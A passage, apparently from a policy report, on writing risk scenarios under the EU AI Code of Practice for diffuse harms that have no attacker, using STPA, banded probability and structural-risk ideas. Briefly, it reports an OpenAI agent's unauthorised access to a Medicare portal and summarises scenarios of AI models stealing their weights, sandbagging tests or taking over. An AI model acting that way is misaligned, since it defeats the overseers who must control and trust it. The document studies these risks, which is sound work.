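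The motive also stays blank. A motive is useful in a scenario when it predicts what the actor will do next. The gang's greed predicts which hospital it will choose and how hard it will try to get past a refusal. Commercial pressure to release the model quickly may well be a real motive, but it doesn't predict the direction or size of the lean.

The harmful event is the part writers are most likely to fill in badly. Election day has a definite date, but it is only when the votes are counted, and the influence came earlier. A writer can instead define a threshold, such as a shift of half a percentage point in the vote, and call crossing it the event. That is legitimate if the writer admits that the threshold is a choice, since no sudden failure occurs when it is crossed.

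| Part | Ransom attack on a hospital | Breach of the Medicare portal | Unintended lean in voting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group | An OpenAI agent | Empty: many contributors, no one in charge |
| Motive | Money | Completing a research task | Empty |
| Access | A paid account | An internet connection | Filled: everyone who asks about a party |
| Step made easier | Finding a flaw | Finding a flaw | Stretched: ordinary advice with slightly altered content |
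| Target | Patient records | A statistics portal, after another body's data proved out of reach | Stretched: voters whom nobody selected |
| Harmful event | Doctors cannot open the records | Unauthorised access on 19 June 2026 | Empty, unless the writer sets a threshold |

When three of the six parts are empty, some writers will make up details to fill them, for example by attributing the unintended lean to a foreign government's campaign of planted articles. The provider will then search its training data, find no such articles, and conclude that the risk is low without measuring the lean in any of the model's answers.

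### Why multiplying misleads

Suppose again that a shopping assistant steers ten million people towards offers that cost €2 more than necessary, and that 80% of them accept. An analyst who follows the attack format will write a pathway for one person, who asks for advice (certain), sees the more expensive offer (certain), accepts it (80%) and loses €2. In a risk matrix, this is rated as high probability and negligible severity. Most companies would accept such a risk without discussion, even though the total loss is €16 million.

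Multiplying across people instead of along the pathway is no better. The chance that all ten million overpay is 0.8 to the power of ten million, which is zero for any practical purpose. The chance that at least one of them overpays is practically 100%. Neither number says anything about the size of the harm, which depends on a sum:

expected total harm = number of people exposed × share affected × average loss

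With so many people, chance barely affects the total. If they decide independently, the number who accept will typically vary by a little over a thousand around eight million, and the total by a few thousand euros around €16 million. The analyst can be nearly certain that the harm will occur, but less sure of the inputs, such as whether the true share is 80% or 40%. Measuring how far the offers differ and how many people follow the advice would be more useful than refining the odds for one shopper.

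Probability still matters for whatever the users have in common. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the next version of the assistant has this fault, which would cause a loss of €16 million. The expected loss is €4 million. If each user had a separate 25% chance of meeting the fault, the loss would be close to €4 million every time. Because they all use the same version, there is instead a 25% chance of losing €16 million and a 75% chance of losing nothing. The average is the same in both cases, but a provider with a limit of €10 million would accept the first and might not accept the second. A scenario for a shared error therefore needs one probability for the common cause and the total loss that would follow from it.

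The Medicare breach shows that large numbers matter for traceable incidents too. If an agent had a one in a hundred million chance of breaking into something on any run, a single run would look safe, but we would expect about ten break-ins in a billion runs. These figures are invented, but OpenAI did have to look through billions of runs.

Adding up the effects is not always enough. A shift in votes that would decide a close election would not change the result where one party is far ahead, so for elections the writer also has to describe how the total shift affects the result.

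### Where the Code assumes an attacker

Much of the Code was plainly written with attackers in mind. Its glossary still mentions "threat modelling", which a reader with a security background will take as a cue to start with an adversary. The Code also requires testers to check that safeguards work under "adversarial pressure". For the security of the model itself, it describes in detail an attacker equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. An equally detailed profile of ordinary users would help a writer of diffuse scenarios.

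Appendix 3.2 has the most practical consequences. Its requirement to match the skill of misuse actors sets no standard for a scenario without such actors. The requirement to match the expected context of use still applies and is quite broad, since testers have to consider integrations planned for the model and known integrations of similar models.

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, also fits diffuse harms poorly. The glossary defines elicitation as enhancing a model so that testers can measure the full range of what it can likely attain. That suits an attack, where the most capable version an attacker can obtain is what matters, but for a diffuse harm the average matters more. A tester who pushes a chatbot until it writes outright propaganda learns something about its limits, but very little about the lean in the answers millions of people get when they ask plain questions. For diffuse scenarios,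 testers should therefore run the model as people normally use it, with realistic questions, and report the average answer along with the worst.

Elsewhere, the Code does not assume an attacker. Its definition of risk modelling requires pathways but does not mention an actor. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen without anyone intending it. Even the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials covers "attacks or accidents". Model evaluations may measure a model's tendencies and effects as well as its capabilities. The suggested sources of background information include surveys and community consultations on how models affect people.

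Loss of control largely fits the format, because scenario writers tend to put the model in the attacker's place. The August 2025 version of METR's template has seventeen scenarios. Five name a human wrongdoer, such as a ransomware gang or someone with basic biology knowledge who wants to make a pathogen. In nearly all of the other twelve, the AI system itself attacks, hides or commits sabotage, for example by stealing its own parameters or deliberately underperforming on a test. The scenario closest to a diffuse harm is a "software singularity", in which safety work fails to keep up after AI takes over most AI research, and even that may end in an AI takeover. None of the seventeen describes ordinary people using a model for ordinary purposes.

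### Harmful manipulation as the borderline case

Harmful manipulation is on the mandatory list, so every signatory has to write a scenario for it, and the format fits some versions of it much better than others. A political consultant who uses a model to write thousands of tailored messages fills all six parts. The format only partly fits a company that trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and so makes it flatter their prejudices. The company is an actor with a motive, but the motive is revenue, and the distortion of beliefs is a side effect. The chatbot with an unintended lean has neither actor nor motive, though it could leave a voter with the same false belief as the other two.

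The Code's term "strategic distortion" favours the consultant. But the same definition also stresses long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and both occur without a campaign. A cautious signatory would put the first scenario under harmful manipulation and the unintended lean under risks to democratic processes, which doesn't require proof of a strategy. The companion chatbot could reasonably go under either heading.

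The template shows how hard it is to specify manipulation. In the earlier version, which followed the third draft of the Code, METR offered a risk tier for manipulation, noted that it was vague, and left the space for scenarios blank. By August 2025 the cyber tier had gained its eight-hour measure, but METR had replaced the vague manipulation tier with an ellipsis and a reminder to define a measurable one. The list of example scenarios had no heading for manipulation. METR did suggest evaluating manipulation through experiments on how persuasive AI-written text is. Its suggested safeguards included not training a model to influence users' opinions covertly and working with applications that reach large populations. But without a scenario, nobody can say which of these tests and safeguards matters most.

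The signatories' taskforce discussed this problem on 27 March 2026, at the meeting on forecasting and manipulation that CADE reported. Transluce suggested sorting scenarios by context of exposure. This probably means starting from the situation in which the model's output reaches a person and leaving open whether anyone intended the effect. Contexts might include a voter asking a chatbot which party suits them, a summary above a list of search results, months of conversation with a companion app, or a post that the reader doesn't know is AI-written.

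A writer who starts from exposure must first find out how many people are in each context, how often and for how long, and whether they have other sources to compare. Intention becomes a detail that may vary within a scenario, so the consultant's messages and the unintended lean can share much of their analysis wherever they reach voters in the same way.

The tests change too. Testers recreate the context, with the product's own instructions and conversations of realistic length, and measure how far the answers or the users' views shift. This is close to matching the expected context of use, which Appendix 3.2 already requires. Safeguards apply to the context instead of the user's account. Vetting customers does nothing about an unintended lean, but showing sources, adding a second perspective or correcting the model could help. The estimate becomes the sum of each exposure multiplied by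 its effect, which avoids the mistake with the shopping assistant. Lund's comparison with chemicals regulation fits well, since chemicals regulators also have to ask how much of a substance reaches people from all sources combined.

Exposure also has disadvantages. A scenario built only on present exposure describes the current context and will miss how an attacker adapts. If a provider protects its own chatbot well, for example, the consultant will move to an application with weaker protection. The provider may also know little about exposure inside other companies' products, or for models that anyone can download. Finally, exposure is only the start of a scenario. The writer still has to say what counts as harm, because a slightly slanted answer does not by itself damage an election.

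### Keeping the format without letting it choose the risks

The actor-and-pathway format is useful because it forces writers to be specific. They must name the step that a model makes easier, so "AI undermines trust" is not enough. The test for that step can be repeated on every new model, which makes results comparable over time and, with some care, between companies. A provider can also see which step each safeguard interrupts, as in the hospital example, and drop any safeguards that interrupt none. The Medicare breach suggests that the format has the same advantages for harms without an attacker, as long as one agent follows one path to one incident.

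Some of these advantages do not depend on the actor. A tester can repeat a set of matched political questions on each new model as easily as a set of hacking challenges. Specifying an actor does give testers a reason to expect persistence and a way to judge whether a safeguard will withstand it, both of which are hard to get otherwise. These are vital for assessing cyber offence but add little when the risk is an unintended political lean.

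The objection to the format is that it favours risks that can be described as an actor following a pathway. Hugging Face comes close to doing this openly, since it wants to keep only cyber offence on the mandatory list, as the one risk concrete enough to measure. OpenAI's insistence on a test for the relevant capability may have a similar effect. Once a risk has a scenario, evaluators can test for it, and the evidence from those tests justifies more scenarios, while a risk without a scenario doesn't gain that evidence.

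The template is weaker evidence for the charge than it looks. METR set out to cover catastrophic risks and called its scenarios examples, "not comprehensive", which may be why manipulation scenarios are missing. In its November 2025 update, METR added that it did not consider the document state of the art, or what it would recommend if there were no legal requirements. Under the Code, providers decide which risks are systemic before they write scenarios, so difficulty in writing a scenario is no ground for removing a risk. The format does seem to steer effort towards attacks, but whether it has also kept diffuse harms off providers' lists is hard to know while the Model Reports remain confidential.

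A provider can guard against both effects by fixing its list of risks before anyone starts writing, and by recording which parts of the format stayed empty for each risk. To decide quickly whether a scenario needs an actor, the writer can remove the actor and the motive and estimate the harm again. Without the gang, the attack on the hospital does not happen. The breach of the Medicare portal would not happen without the agent, but it could happen without any ill intent. For the lean in voting advice, the estimate does not change, so the writer should measure the answers instead of looking for a culprit.

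## Starting from functions and controls instead of an attacker

Accidents have no attacker either, and safety engineers have spent decades explaining them. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe how rental cars once stopped ferry service in Washington State. A local company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. The cars would not start in port, so the ferries had to wait for tow trucks. The device and the ferries both worked as intended, so a search for a culprit or a broken part would have found nothing.

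Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the premise that harm occurs when nobody keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not any part of it has broken. The analyst starts from what the system does and who is responsible for controlling it. This is promising for diffuse harms, where a scenario writer has no actor or motive to name, because the writer can ask instead why the people who could have stopped the harm did not.

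### A health agency's assistant, step by step

Suppose a national health agency puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about symptoms, medicines and vaccines. A contractor built it on a general-purpose model, and it handles 200,000 conversations a week. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The analyst begins with losses, meaning anything of value that a stakeholder would find unacceptable to lose. Here these are people's health, doctors' time and the public's justified trust in official advice. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. "The model hallucinates" is not a hazard because it describes a component, so it belongs among the causes. "A flu epidemic" is not one either, because the agency cannot control it. "The assistant gives unsafe advice" is too vague to use until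 someone defines "unsafe".

For a diffuse harm, it helps to write the hazard as a rate: of the people who describe symptoms that need a doctor the same day, the service tells more than 5% to wait. Nurses on a telephone line make this mistake too, so a limit of zero would rule out every service. The analyst then restates the hazard as a constraint. The share must stay at or below 5%, and if it goes above that, the agency must notice and correct it within, say, a week.

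The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. The table gives the same information.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model | Updates or withdraws a version | Its own tests, customers' complaints |
| Agency's medical team | The advice policy | Instructs the assistant, switches it off | 200 sampled conversations a week, complaints |
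| Contractor | The software around the model | Chooses the model version | Error logs, requests from the agency |
| Assistant | A person's next step | Advises waiting, a doctor or an ambulance | Whatever the person types |

The assistant's advice counts as a control action even though people may ignore it, since Leveson and Thomas do not assume that anyone obeys. Drawing the diagram can already expose a flaw, which here is that no arrow leads back from the hospitals. Doctors see the patients who came too late, but they do not know what the assistant told them and could not change its advice if they did. The medical team, which could change the advice, never hears about those patients.

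In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The next table lists these for the medical team's power to instruct the assistant.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The team gives no new instruction after an update has made the assistant more reassuring |
| The controller takes it | The team tells the assistant to discourage visits while an infection that needs early treatment is spreading |
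| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team passes on a changed medical recommendation three weeks late |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The team leaves an instruction to stay at home in force after the outbreak has ended |

Each entry has to describe the real situation, not what the controller believes about it, because mistaken beliefs belong in the next step. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but this applies only to control actions already in the diagram. If the analyst forgot that the provider can update the model, going through the four categories will not reveal the omission.

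The last step is to write a loss scenario, which explains why an unsafe control action might happen. A scenario for the first row of the table could run as follows. Users have complained that the model sends everyone to hospital, so the provider trains the next version to be less alarming. The contractor's software switches to that version automatically. About 10,000 people a week describe symptoms that need same-day care. The old version wrongly told 4% of them to wait, and the new one tells 6%, so 200 more people a week stay at home when they should not. The medical team believes nothing has changed, because its weekly sample of 200 conversations contains only about ten urgent ones. Reviewers used to find two mistakes every five weeks and now find three. The additional late patients are spread across 300 hospitals, so each sees fewer than one a week.

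No one in this scenario intends harm, and every organisation does its job more or less as agreed, but the scenario is still specific enough to act on. The contractor could keep using the old version until both versions have answered the same 5,000 descriptions of urgent symptoms. The old version would make about 200 mistakes and the new one about 300, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

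Leveson and Thomas also ask for scenarios in which the controller gives the right command but the system doesn't carry it out. For example, the medical team might promptly send the correct instruction, but the assistant might still not follow it in long conversations or in Polish.

A provider writing under the Code would then consider more than the one agency. Insurers, pharmacies and other countries' agencies may use the same model, so the provider sits at the top of many such diagrams. One update is a single control action with the same effect in all of them, and the provider is the only controller that can anticipate this.

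### What analysts have found so far

The closest published case to the health agency comes from a welfare office. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for benefits. The tool applies written legal rules and contains no general-purpose model. Staff from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups annotated a map of the system, and the researchers used their comments in the analysis.

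In one of the resulting loss scenarios, the city may be handling complaints one at a time, so nobody adds them up, notices that the same error keeps recurring or asks the developer to correct it. The city's impact assessment gave no error rate, calling the matter "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that the tool had violated anyone's rights, so the scenario describes only a possible harm. The gap is the same as in the health example, but here it comes from a real organisation's documents.

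Civil society staff questioned the technical details and added routes for complaints, while city staff added the political bodies that had commissioned the tool. The ombudsmen's staff contributed least, though one of them observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. A provider that draws its diagram without outsiders will probably miss some of these points, and even a good diagram conveys little of how people experience the harm.

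Work on the most advanced models has concentrated on loss of control. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company might supervise a coding agent on its own premises. In one scenario, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something dangerous, because the warning sat in a queue or approval was slow. They also used a related method to examine companies' published safety frameworks, which named someone who could widen an agent's deployment before an audit but nobody who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have someone who can narrow it.

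Their most useful result for diffuse harms came from a third technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in everyday work can combine. In one pattern, staff spend several months granting exceptions, deleting monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leaving review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures lie behind all of them, so the safeguards weaken together and a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the rest. In the health agency, a medical team that never receives bad news might cut its weekly sample from 200 conversations to 50. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a company's operations, so their patterns are hypotheses that someone inside a company would need to check.

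*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is more general. It takes the simplest arrangement, a human controller supervising a process that contains an AI system, and lists ways the AI's characteristics could cause each part of it to fail. For example, an AI system might act faster than its supervisor can follow. Analysts can use the list as prompts in the last step of STPA. Barrett and colleagues also cite an earlier application to AI, by Mylius, which found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This finding is encouraging, but it is not a test of the method on harms to society.

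STPA takes a lot of work, which language models can reduce. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a model drafted 50 loss scenarios from a control diagram, and annotators who knew the method judged 49 correct and useful. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also reports that language models worked through the checklist of unsafe actions effectively. These results concern the quality of what the models wrote, but a reviewer also needs to know what they left out. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find the gaps. This matters more now that a long, plausible list takes almost no effort to produce.

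### Putting probabilities back in

STPA's developers designed it not to produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery whose maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations produce such figures by multiplying a series of small failure probabilities, sometimes on the manufacturer's word, and then ignore the risk because the result is so low. Failure rates also don't cover accidents like the one on the ferries, in which no component failed.

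But a signatory of the Code still has to estimate probability and severity, and a list of loss scenarios doesn't tell it which to deal with first. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) return to a technique that became prominent in the Apollo space programme and that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. They accept much of the criticism of the technique, since a neural network has no pumps or valves with known failure rates and its behaviour can change with every update. They still estimate risk numerically, but with coarser numbers.

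Assessors start from aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. The health assistant can write convincing advice, has medical knowledge that may be out of date, and reaches patients through an official website. Going through the aspects one by one is meant to stop assessors from considering only widely discussed risks.

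Assessors then trace causal chains in both directions. Working forwards from the assistant's out-of-date knowledge, an assessor might reason that it applies an old threshold for fever, some parents wait a day too long, and their children arrive at hospital sicker than necessary. Working backwards, the assessor could start with a week when intensive care units across a country are full and ask what would have to be true for the assistant to have contributed. Thousands of people would need to have received the same poor advice that week, which points to a recent update and to everyone's reliance on one model. For diffuse harms, working backwards is probably the better place to start, because it shows why a mistake matters.

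Finally, the assessor places likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example one for each order of magnitude. In the health scenario, 200 additional people a week comes to about 10,000 a year. If between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of them suffer serious harm, the total is between ten and a hundred people a year. The likelihood band describes the chance that a year's updates include a shift of this size, and tests on earlier updates would be good evidence for it.

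Bands can hide a diffuse harm if the assessor applies them to the wrong quantity. The old version gave 400 people a week the wrong advice and the new one gives 600. Both figures fall between a hundred and a thousand, so comparing their bands shows no change. The assessor has to assign a band to the difference, which is 200 people a week.

Carlucci and colleagues considered numerical modelling for loss of control but rejected it because they found no established way to divide the pathway into steps, no past catastrophes to count and no mature tests of how models tend to behave. They also thought that estimates from public documents would only look quantitative. Their objection is strong for loss of control but much weaker for bad health advice, because hospitals have recorded late diagnoses for decades and anyone can put test questions to the assistant. Wisakanto and colleagues wrote their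 framework with catastrophes in mind, but it may work better for familiar kinds of diffuse harm.

The method also requires assessors to write down their assumptions, including awkward ones such as how many people follow the assistant's advice. That record may well be more useful than the final report card of risk levels, because a later assessor can replace a bad assumption without starting again.

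### Seven dimensions for checking a draft

A writer who already has a draft may only need to know what is missing from it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions and applies these dimensions to six possible catastrophes, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm. The table compares Chin's profile of CBRN risk with a first draft of the health scenario, in which an update makes the advice worse and people who follow it fall ill.

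| Dimension | CBRN profile | Health draft | What the draft leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: deliberate or not | Deliberate | Not deliberate | Firms that plant claims about their medicines online |
| Competency: the model succeeds or fails at something | Succeeds | Fails | Its success at sounding trustworthy, which makes people comply |
| Entity: humans, AI or both | Humans | AI | The contractor whose software let the update through |
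| Polarity: one agent or several | One | One | Booking agents and search summaries that repeat the advice |
| Linearity: a straight chain or not | Straight | Straight | Crowded hospitals, which lead the agency to discourage visits further |
| Reach: only those involved, or others too | Only those involved | Only those involved | Relatives who catch an infection from someone told to wait |
| Order: direct effects or later ones | Direct | Direct | People who ignore the agency in the next outbreak |

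The draft differs from the CBRN profile in the first three rows and matches it in the other four. It has no attacker but keeps the structure of an attack, with one agent, a straight chain of events, victims who were all part of the conversation, and no further consequences. Many first drafts about societal harm probably look like this because people are familiar with attack scenarios.

A writer can also use the seven dimensions to choose what to do next. For deliberate risks, Chin lists measures such as checking customers' identities. For unintentional ones, Chin lists analysing the causes of incidents and improving accountability. Chin recommends STPA for risks that do not follow a straight chain, so the dimensions can also help a writer decide whether this longer method is worth the effort.

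Some of the classifications are open to dispute. Chin gives CBRN risk an internal reach, meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those involved in the activity, yet most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in it. If a specialist can make such a questionable classification, two employees of a provider will sometimes disagree, so the dimensions are more reliable as questions to consider than as scores. They also omit two features that matter for diffuse harms and that a writer should add: how long the harm takes to appear and how small each contribution to it is.

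### When nobody is in charge

The three methods can be used together. A provider could check a draft against Chin's dimensions in an afternoon, use STPA on the scenarios that turn out to be complicated, and estimate the results in bands.

| Method | What it demands | What it yields | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | A system boundary, agreed losses, people who know how the system works | Loss scenarios and requirements for named controllers | Gives no ranking or probability; struggles where nobody is in charge |
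| Probabilistic assessment (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Evidence for each link, and someone willing to estimate | Bands of likelihood and severity, recorded assumptions | Small changes vanish inside a band; some risks have no precedents |
| Seven dimensions (Chin) | A draft and a short discussion | A list of omissions | Explains no causes and estimates nothing |

All of these methods are weaker when the system is society, and STPA has the most trouble because control is its central idea. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. They do count laws, insurance, courts and culture as forms of control, and they apply the method to whole companies. But a company has managers who can agree on the problem and rearrange the departments, whereas an electorate has none.

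Published applications to AI avoid this difficulty by limiting their scope. Barrett and colleagues leave systems without a single controller to later work. Carlucci and colleagues limit their analysis to the company, arguing that including losses to society would make "an analysis too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". This is sensible given that they wanted requirements a company could carry out. As a result, though, the best worked examples of the new method don't cover the harms that most need it.

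The first step of STPA, identifying the losses to prevent, is also difficult. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) cites disagreement about which outcomes of AI are acceptable as a reason for adapting the method. Everyone involved in a ferry service wants the cars to arrive safely, but a shift of half a percentage point in an election is one party's loss and another's gain. An analyst can avoid this problem by defining the loss as something all parties have a stake in, such as voters' access to balanced information, but then has to defend a definition of balance.

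It also matters whether a missing controller ought to exist. If fifteen national health agencies choose the same model, each partly because the others did, every purchase may be sensible while nobody counts how many countries now depend on one provider's updates. STPA handles this case well because an empty box in the diagram is a finding, as the missing authority to narrow deployment was for Carlucci and colleagues. The remedy is to give some European body the job of counting. But a diagram that showed voters' opinions as a process with a controller above them would describe something a democracy should not have, so the analyst should deliberately leave the controller's box empty.

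An analyst can still use STPA by putting the provider and the companies that build on its model inside the boundary and treating the electorate as part of the environment. The hazard is that the model's answers favour one party by more than a set margin, and the worst-case environment is a close election in which many people ask a chatbot for advice. The provider can measure and correct this bias without claiming any authority over voters. This approach works when a harm passes through something that somebody controls. It leaves out how voters, parties and newspapers would adapt to the chatbot over the years, because the analysis treats the environment as fixed.

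### The AI Office's modelling contract

The AI Office has paid for help with this problem. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had supported the drafting of the Code, announced that the Office had selected it to work on sociotechnical risk assessment for general-purpose models. Sociotechnical risks here are those that arise from a model together with the people and institutions around it. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. The consultancy's partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

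They have to develop a risk modelling approach and tools for identifying and assessing risks, design a technical toolkit for compliance, and set up a framework for monitoring risks with regular reports. They will also carry out evaluations whenever the AI Office needs them. The stated purpose is to support enforcement of the AI Act, so the Office could come to use the resulting risk models as the standard for checking a provider's own scenarios.

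The announcement does not name a modelling method or give dates for the individual deliverables. The contract spans the next review of the Code, which would be a natural time to add guidance on scenarios. But the contract ends more than two years after the Commission's enforcement powers began, and providers will release many models in that time. Signatories have to choose a method for each model and be ready to defend it to the AI Office.

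## Describing slow change that no one intends

Control diagrams are poorly suited to describing a society that adapts to AI over several years, because they treat that society as a fixed environment. For some harms, the adaptation is itself the harm. For example, an office gives routine work to a model, its staff get out of practice, and so the office gives the model more. There is no attacker, and each decision looks sensible at the time. A scenario for such a harm still needs a mechanism that leads from one step to the next, usually an incentive or a feedback loop (a chain of effects whose last link strengthens or weakens the first).

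### A third category beside misuse and accident

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. They proposed also examining how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, which they called a structural perspective. One of their examples is the European railways before the First World War. According to an interpretation that historians still dispute, the railways helped to start and widen the war without malfunctioning or being misused, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

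Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. Uber's new chief executive was also reportedly considering closing the unit.

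The most useful part of the article for a scenario writer is its test of whether a change in one person's behaviour could greatly reduce the chance of harm. It could if the cause is misuse or an accident, but if the cause is structural, the risk stays roughly the same. To apply the test, the writer replaces each participant with someone more careful and asks whether the harm would happen anyway. This goes further than removing the actor and the motive from an attack scenario, which shows only that the harm needs no culprit. The answer is mixed in the Uber case, because one stubborn engineer might have kept the brake on, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure.

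The third category is now standard, although its name varies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and classes effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks. The report uses "systemic" more narrowly than the AI Act, under which a cyber-attack can also be a systemic risk.

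*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that the category has blurred edges, because most harms have some structural causes. The word "structural" can also excuse people. In the discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter points out that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Calling a harm structural describes how it arises, but does not show that a provider could do nothing about it.

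### What takes the actor's place

In several of the best-known examples, the harm comes from competition rather than from an attacker. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues whichever agents take part in it, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this as essentially the same idea as a structural cause. Critch and Stuart Russell included a story of this kind in their 2023 taxonomy of risks to society, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes. In the story, companies automate their internal work to operate faster, and they prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. In time these companies form a closed "production web" that no longer needs human workers or customers and so has no commercial reason to protect human well-being.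 A company that became more scrupulous would presumably lose business to the rest.

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from companies to culture and the state. They argue that such systems serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. A government funded by oil has less reason to do so, and one funded by taxes on AI profits might be in the same position. The loop can start before the technology is ready. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", employers and workers invest less in learning a task once people expect AI to take it over, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary.

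*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a risk that comes more from accumulation than from competition. Smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have withstood causes a permanent collapse. This happens in four stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through connected systems, a phase in which the effects amplify one another, and an abrupt transition. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks of household devices, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Attackers cause some of these disruptions, but nobody plans the combination.

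Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, presents three claims as plausible without trying to prove them: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will do much more damage together than separately, and that they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The harms may make one another worse because some of them may reduce a society's capacity to deal with the others. The model focuses on this steady loss of capacity rather than on the actions of a particular actor. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, and repeated emergencies use up money and staff. Rich people who can buy protection from the damage have little reason to act, while disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

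Two other works are useful at different scales. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) offers a classification of structural risks and their drivers rather than a narrative, with a research agenda for simulating how those drivers interact. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) examines the companies that build AI. Drawing on three past technological disasters, it argues that a developer can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those same processes.

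Most of these works concern the fate of humanity or whole societies. A provider writing under the Code usually needs something much smaller, such as one loop that runs through a few thousand workplaces and does noticeable harm within ten years.

### From a loop to a scenario

None of these works sets out instructions for writing a scenario, but between them they contain most of what a procedure needs. Suppose that a tax office starts using a general-purpose model to draft assessments. Its staff check 100,000 complicated tax returns a year. (The office and all its figures are invented.)

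The writer begins with the *starting conditions*. Bales explicitly assumes, among other things, that no single actor dominates the world and that change is slow enough for people to follow, so the argument is conditional on those assumptions. For the tax office, the conditions are that the model drafts acceptable assessments cheaply, that officials still sign each one, that the workload is growing, and that no rule requires anyone to practise without the model. If a law required such practice, the scenario would no longer apply.

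The next part of the scenario is *the loop*, written as a series of links that could each turn out to be false. When the office delegates more, officials get less practice, and their skill declines. Less skilled officials take longer over the returns they still do themselves, so the model looks better by comparison and the office delegates more. If officials keep their skills by checking the model's drafts, the second link fails and there is no loop.

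The third task is to record *who gains at each turn*. These gains play the role that motive plays in an attack scenario. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people and institutions need only follow their local incentives for the change to happen. Here the manager clears a backlog, the officials go home on time, the finance ministry spends less on training, and taxpayers get quicker answers. Some years later, a taxpayer loses out because nobody spots a mistake in their assessment. If nobody gains at a given step, the loop will probably stall there.

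The next element is *observable signs with dates*. Kulveit and colleagues suggest many things to measure, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, but they don't give the values they expect or when they expect them. A scenario for one office can give both. It might predict that after two years the office will delegate 60% of its assessments to the model, up from 50%, and that officials tested without the model will score about 80% of their original result.

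Finally, the writer has to identify *the point after which reversal is hard*. The literature is least helpful here. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the critical thresholds to later work, and Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among their open research questions. In the tax office, a reasonable choice is when too few experienced officials remain to train new ones. Suppose this happens when average skill falls below half its original level. After that, the office could recover only by recruiting experts from elsewhere or waiting years for beginners to learn without much help.

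### The tax office in numbers

Skill here means the average score on a test without the model, starting at 100%. Assume that each year it falls by a fifth of the share of work that the office delegates:

skill next year = skill this year × (1 − 0.2 × share delegated)

If the office delegates half its work, officials lose 10% of their remaining skill each year. After seven years they have 48% (0.9^7) of the skill they started with.

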